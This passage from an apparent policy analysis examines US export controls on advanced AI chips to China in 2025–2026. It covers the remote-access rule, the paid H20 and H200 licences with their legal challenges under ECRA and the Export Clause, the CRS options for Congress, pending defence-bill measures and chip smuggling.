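BIS formally removed the Framework on 19 November 2026, 18 months after announcing the rescission, in the rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule abolished the worldwide licence requirement, the country caps and the control on model weights. It kept some parts of the Framework, including the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) notes. In its press release, BIS credits the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for a BIS rule.

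The new rule is a limited replacement: it covers rented computing and diversion through third countries but has no general system of tiers. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and has exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

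While Congress was still considering a bill on remote access, BIS tackled the problem Singh had described three years earlier. It controlled the chips according to who would use them, which leaves the 2009 opinion partly intact. The new limit applies to more Chinese customers than the Framework's cloud measures did, because it covers running models as well as training them. By the same rough calculation, a customer renting 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations.

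BIS restored the earlier licence requirements by country group to prevent diversion, and added five countries where it saw a high risk of it: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with a US headquarters or parent can still receive chips in these countries without a licence if the exporter files reports. All five had been in Tier II, where American cloud companies would have needed approval and faced limits on how much they could build. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

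## Paid licences for sales to China, and the options CRS gave Congress

While the Commerce Department was abandoning its worldwide caps, it also reversed its policy on sales to China. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for sales there of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2023 limits. By August it was granting licences, and officials expected a share of the revenue.

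### From a licence requirement to paid sales

R48642 gives conflicting dates. One table dates BIS's first controls on the H20 to May 2025, although a footnote cites an Nvidia filing from April. The same table dates BIS's grant of the H20 licence to July, while the text dates the approval of both the H20 and AMD's MI308 to August.

Company records place the H20 licence requirement in April 2025, a month before the May date. According to MLex's *Nvidia faces license requirement as US restricts H20 chip sales to China* (2025), the government told Nvidia on 9 April that the H20 would need a licence, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered the MI308 and could cost it about $800 million.

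The H20 licences date from August. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, the company said the government had begun reviewing applications in late July and some Chinese customers had since received licences. Its filing, quoted by the news site Capital Brief, also dates the licences to August. The July date in R48642 probably comes from press reports that month that sales would resume. The date of the MI308 licences is less certain, because AMD's applications were still under review when it announced its second-quarter results, according to HotHardware's *AMD Posts Record Q2 Earnings Despite Big Hit*.

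The payment was also less settled than Sutter's phrase "under terms" suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of H20 revenue but had published no regulation requiring it. Nvidia warned investors that such a request could expose the company to litigation.

The sums involved turned out to be small. Kress had said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased, which would have made the government's 15% share $300 million to $750 million. By November, Nvidia had earned only about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library, which would make that share about $7.5 million. Beijing's reaction is a likely reason. Sutter reports that Chinese regulators raised security concerns about the H20 and effectively blacklisted another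 Nvidia chip, the B40.

### Dependence on American chips, or help with China's gaps

In favour of selling, Sutter says only that removing controls on advanced chips could promote US competitiveness and "possibly increase PRC entities' reliance on U.S. firms". She does not explain how that reliance would work. The usual argument is that developers who build their software around Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, which deprives Huawei of customers it needs in order to improve.

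Opponents answer that sales would reduce the American lead by supplying what China cannot yet make well. A Chinese company that bought an H20, for example, also got its high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce and may be the chokepoint for Huawei's own AI chips.

Events since August 2025 have mostly weakened the argument for reliance, which works only if Chinese companies buy the chips and Beijing lets them. Sutter suggests Beijing may use its security complaints to press for more advanced chips. But H20 sales were also too small to have filled much of China's gap. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, the more powerful chips approved later. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

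Some former US officials object to trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions. They told reporters that this could contradict past American practice, which was to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. In July 2025, for example, BIS dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. The objection would hold even if the H20 posed little military risk, because winning concessions by withholding magnets gives China a reason to withhold them again.

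### How the payment became a tariff

Sutter identified two possible legal obstacles to the 15% share. The Constitution's Export Clause bars federal taxes and duties on exports, though not user fees. ECRA also prohibits BIS from collecting fees "for considering or issuing export licenses", in Sutter's paraphrase of 50 U.S.C. 4815(c).

Zirpoli and Elsea quote different wording, which bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. This wording doesn't name BIS, so it could cover money that another agency collects. It also doesn't mention issuing a licence, which might help a company or official argue that a share of later sales falls outside the ban.

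In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a 25% payment. The administration put this into effect with two measures in January 2026. A proclamation on 14 January imposed a 25% import tariff on certain advanced chips under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962. A BIS rule the next day allowed case-by-case review of licences for those chips, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tested them first.

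The H200 is made in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States for testing. The importer pays the tariff at that point. If BIS grants a licence, the exporter can then send the chip to China. Zirpoli and Elsea examine the arrangement under three laws but do not say whether a court would uphold it.

**Section 232** lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods brought in in quantities or circumstances that threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging licence fees. In February 2026, it ruled that an emergency-powers law did not authorise tariffs, but noted that Section 232 does authorise duties. The dispute is over whether this tariff adjusts imports. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, consumer products and several other uses, so the tariff may apply to little besides chips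 bound for China. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States depended too heavily on foreign chips, and a tax on chips that enter the country only for testing does little to reduce that dependence. Zirpoli and Elsea suggest that a court might see the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs".

Supporters can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States. Courts have also tended to defer to presidents on tariffs, although the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may have weakened that deference.

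Zirpoli and Elsea add that the administration announced the arrangement four months before the Secretary's report, which might suggest that the report was a pretext. But the gap was at most about six weeks, since the H200 announcement came in December and the proclamation relying on the report came in mid-January. They seem to have counted from the H20 deal in August, which they elsewhere treat as a separate arrangement.

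The scope of ECRA's fee ban depends on the phrase "in connection with", which no court appears to have interpreted. Opponents can point out that the tariff and the licensing rule came a day apart and cover the same chips. Supporters can say that the two don't match exactly, because the tariff might apply to chips that never leave the United States and would not apply to any that Nvidia made there and exported.

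The Supreme Court has read the Export Clause broadly. It struck down a tax on bills of lading (the documents that accompany shipments) and taxes on marine insurance for exports, but it allowed a tax on the whole net income of a company that mainly exported. The administration's best argument is that it taxes the H200 when the chip enters the country. Opponents can answer that the chips would probably not enter the country without BIS's testing rule, so the tariff falls on goods already in the course of export. A user-fee defence looks weak because a fee must roughly match the cost of a government service, and the tariff is a percentage of the chip's value.

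The testing requirement may have made the constitutional problem worse. The Export Clause covers goods "exported from any State", and a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China arguably doesn't qualify. Sending the chips through an American laboratory allowed the administration to tax them as imports, but it also made them exports from the United States. Congress could amend Section 232 or ECRA to permit the arrangement, but it could not authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

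Courts may never decide these legal questions. To sue, a plaintiff needs standing, which generally means a concrete injury that a court can remedy. The companies paying the tariff have the clearest injury, but if they won, the government could refuse their licences. People who oppose the sales on security grounds would struggle to show that the tariff harms them personally. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in Delaware in January 2026, citing ECRA's fee ban, but they sought company records, not an end to the arrangement. Zirpoli and Elsea conclude that Congress's response may decide, in practice, whether the executive branch can make such deals.

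### The options in R48642

Sutter writes that Congress could either bar profit sharing in exchange for licences or let BIS charge fees. Barring profit sharing could remove the doubt about the phrase "in connection with" in ECRA's fee ban. Allowing fees would reverse that ban, but a percentage charge could still violate the Export Clause, so Congress would probably have to tie the fee to BIS's costs. Sutter notes that the clause does not bar user fees but does not apply this point to the option of letting BIS charge fees.

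Congress could also write the BIS rules issued since 2022 into statute, so that the executive branch could no longer loosen them alone. Under such a law, BIS could not have moved the H200 to case-by-case review with a new regulation. The drawback, which Sutter doesn't mention, is that fixed limits become outdated quickly. BIS had to replace its first chip threshold after a year. Taken literally, her option would also have written the AI Diffusion Framework into statute, because it was still in the regulations.

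Several options would give Congress more information. P.L. 119-34 now requires BIS to report annually on licences and end-user checks. Sutter suggests that Congress could assess this report regularly and make sure BIS supplies its licensing decisions, product classification rulings and export data. Members could then see how often BIS approves sales despite a presumption of denial. Congress could also tell BIS to resume its annual public reports on trade with China, which it has not issued since 2022, so that researchers and companies could follow the controls too.

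Sutter also suggests a BIS study of China's progress in chips, including how much American support contributed and whether Chinese firms can produce good chips consistently and in volume. The study would help most with the dispute over the H20, because the case for selling that chip to China depends partly on how soon Chinese suppliers could serve the same customers.

The last option she gives Congress is to consider controls on parts of the supply chain that remain open to China. Elsewhere in R48642 she says these include some equipment, rented computing, older types of chip, materials, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff.

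Some of the list's wording also leans towards tighter control and oversight. Sutter writes that codifying the rules would "counter PRC and industry pressure to dilute or reverse such rules", which puts American companies' objections in the same category as Beijing's. She offers no option to raise the thresholds, speed up licensing or measure the cost to American firms, although exporters had complained to GAO about lost business. This may be partly because the executive branch can already loosen controls without Congress, so legislation is more useful for restraining it. But that doesn't explain the lack of a cost study, which Congress could order as easily as a study of Chinese progress.

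### What happened to the bills

R48642 named the first four measures below, and the legal analysis of March 2026 named the fifth.

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act | Require security mechanisms to detect the diversion of exported chips | A House committee passed a version in March 2026; leaders have agreed to add it to the annual defence bill |
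| H.R. 2683 | Extend export licensing to remote access | Not enacted; the defence bill is due to include separate language on remote access |
| S.Amdt. 3505, GAIN AI Act | Make exporters certify that US buyers had first refusal on advanced chips | Dropped from last year's defence bill |
| S. 1473 | Create a whistleblower programme for export violations | Introduced in 2025; not among the three chip bills bound for the defence bill |
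| H.R. 6875, AI OVERWATCH Act | Generally bar licences for certain chips to China unless Congress approves | Leaders have agreed to add a different version to the defence bill |

(In R48642, Sutter describes H.R. 2683 as a bill "to require remote access for export licensed trade", which gets it backwards.)

The defence bill matters because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing denounced the planned chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip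 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal writes that Scott's was the last approval the measures needed, though negotiators had not yet released the final text.

The OVERWATCH text would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. For other advanced chips, it would give Congress 30 days to block a licence, and the sale would go ahead if Congress did nothing. Congress could block a licence only by passing a law, so it would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto of a president who wanted the sale. The earlier bill Zirpoli and Elsea described was much stronger, because a sale could not go ahead unless Congress passed a law approving it.

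The third measure in the package, the MATCH Act, addresses Sutter's suggestion about the wider supply chain. It would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their controls. None of the three measures, as Faisal describes them, deals with the payments. Nvidia could still apply to sell H200s to China, and the 25% tariff would remain.

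### Smuggling

On the day Scott backed the bills, his committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Senators asked about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. Scott also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*.

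Both of Huang's statements could be true. In a prepared statement, published by CBS News as *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia had not knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China. Sutter had pointed out that a seller's liability under BIS's rules depends largely on what it knew. None of Sutter's own options directly targets smuggling. The closest is the annual report, which covers checks on end users, but those checks do little about buyers who never applied for a licence.

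The Chip Security Act is more direct, but it leaves much to the Commerce Department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a lay reader's critique of the committee's text, points out that the department could choose "periodic" inspections over location checks, which might give a buyer time to move incriminating items off-site before inspectors arrived. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement. Technical difficulty now seems a weaker objection. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that tracking was feasible, according to an *MIT Technology Review* story relayed by Newsroom America. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

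Senators also want to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department licenses the sales and enforces the controls. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.
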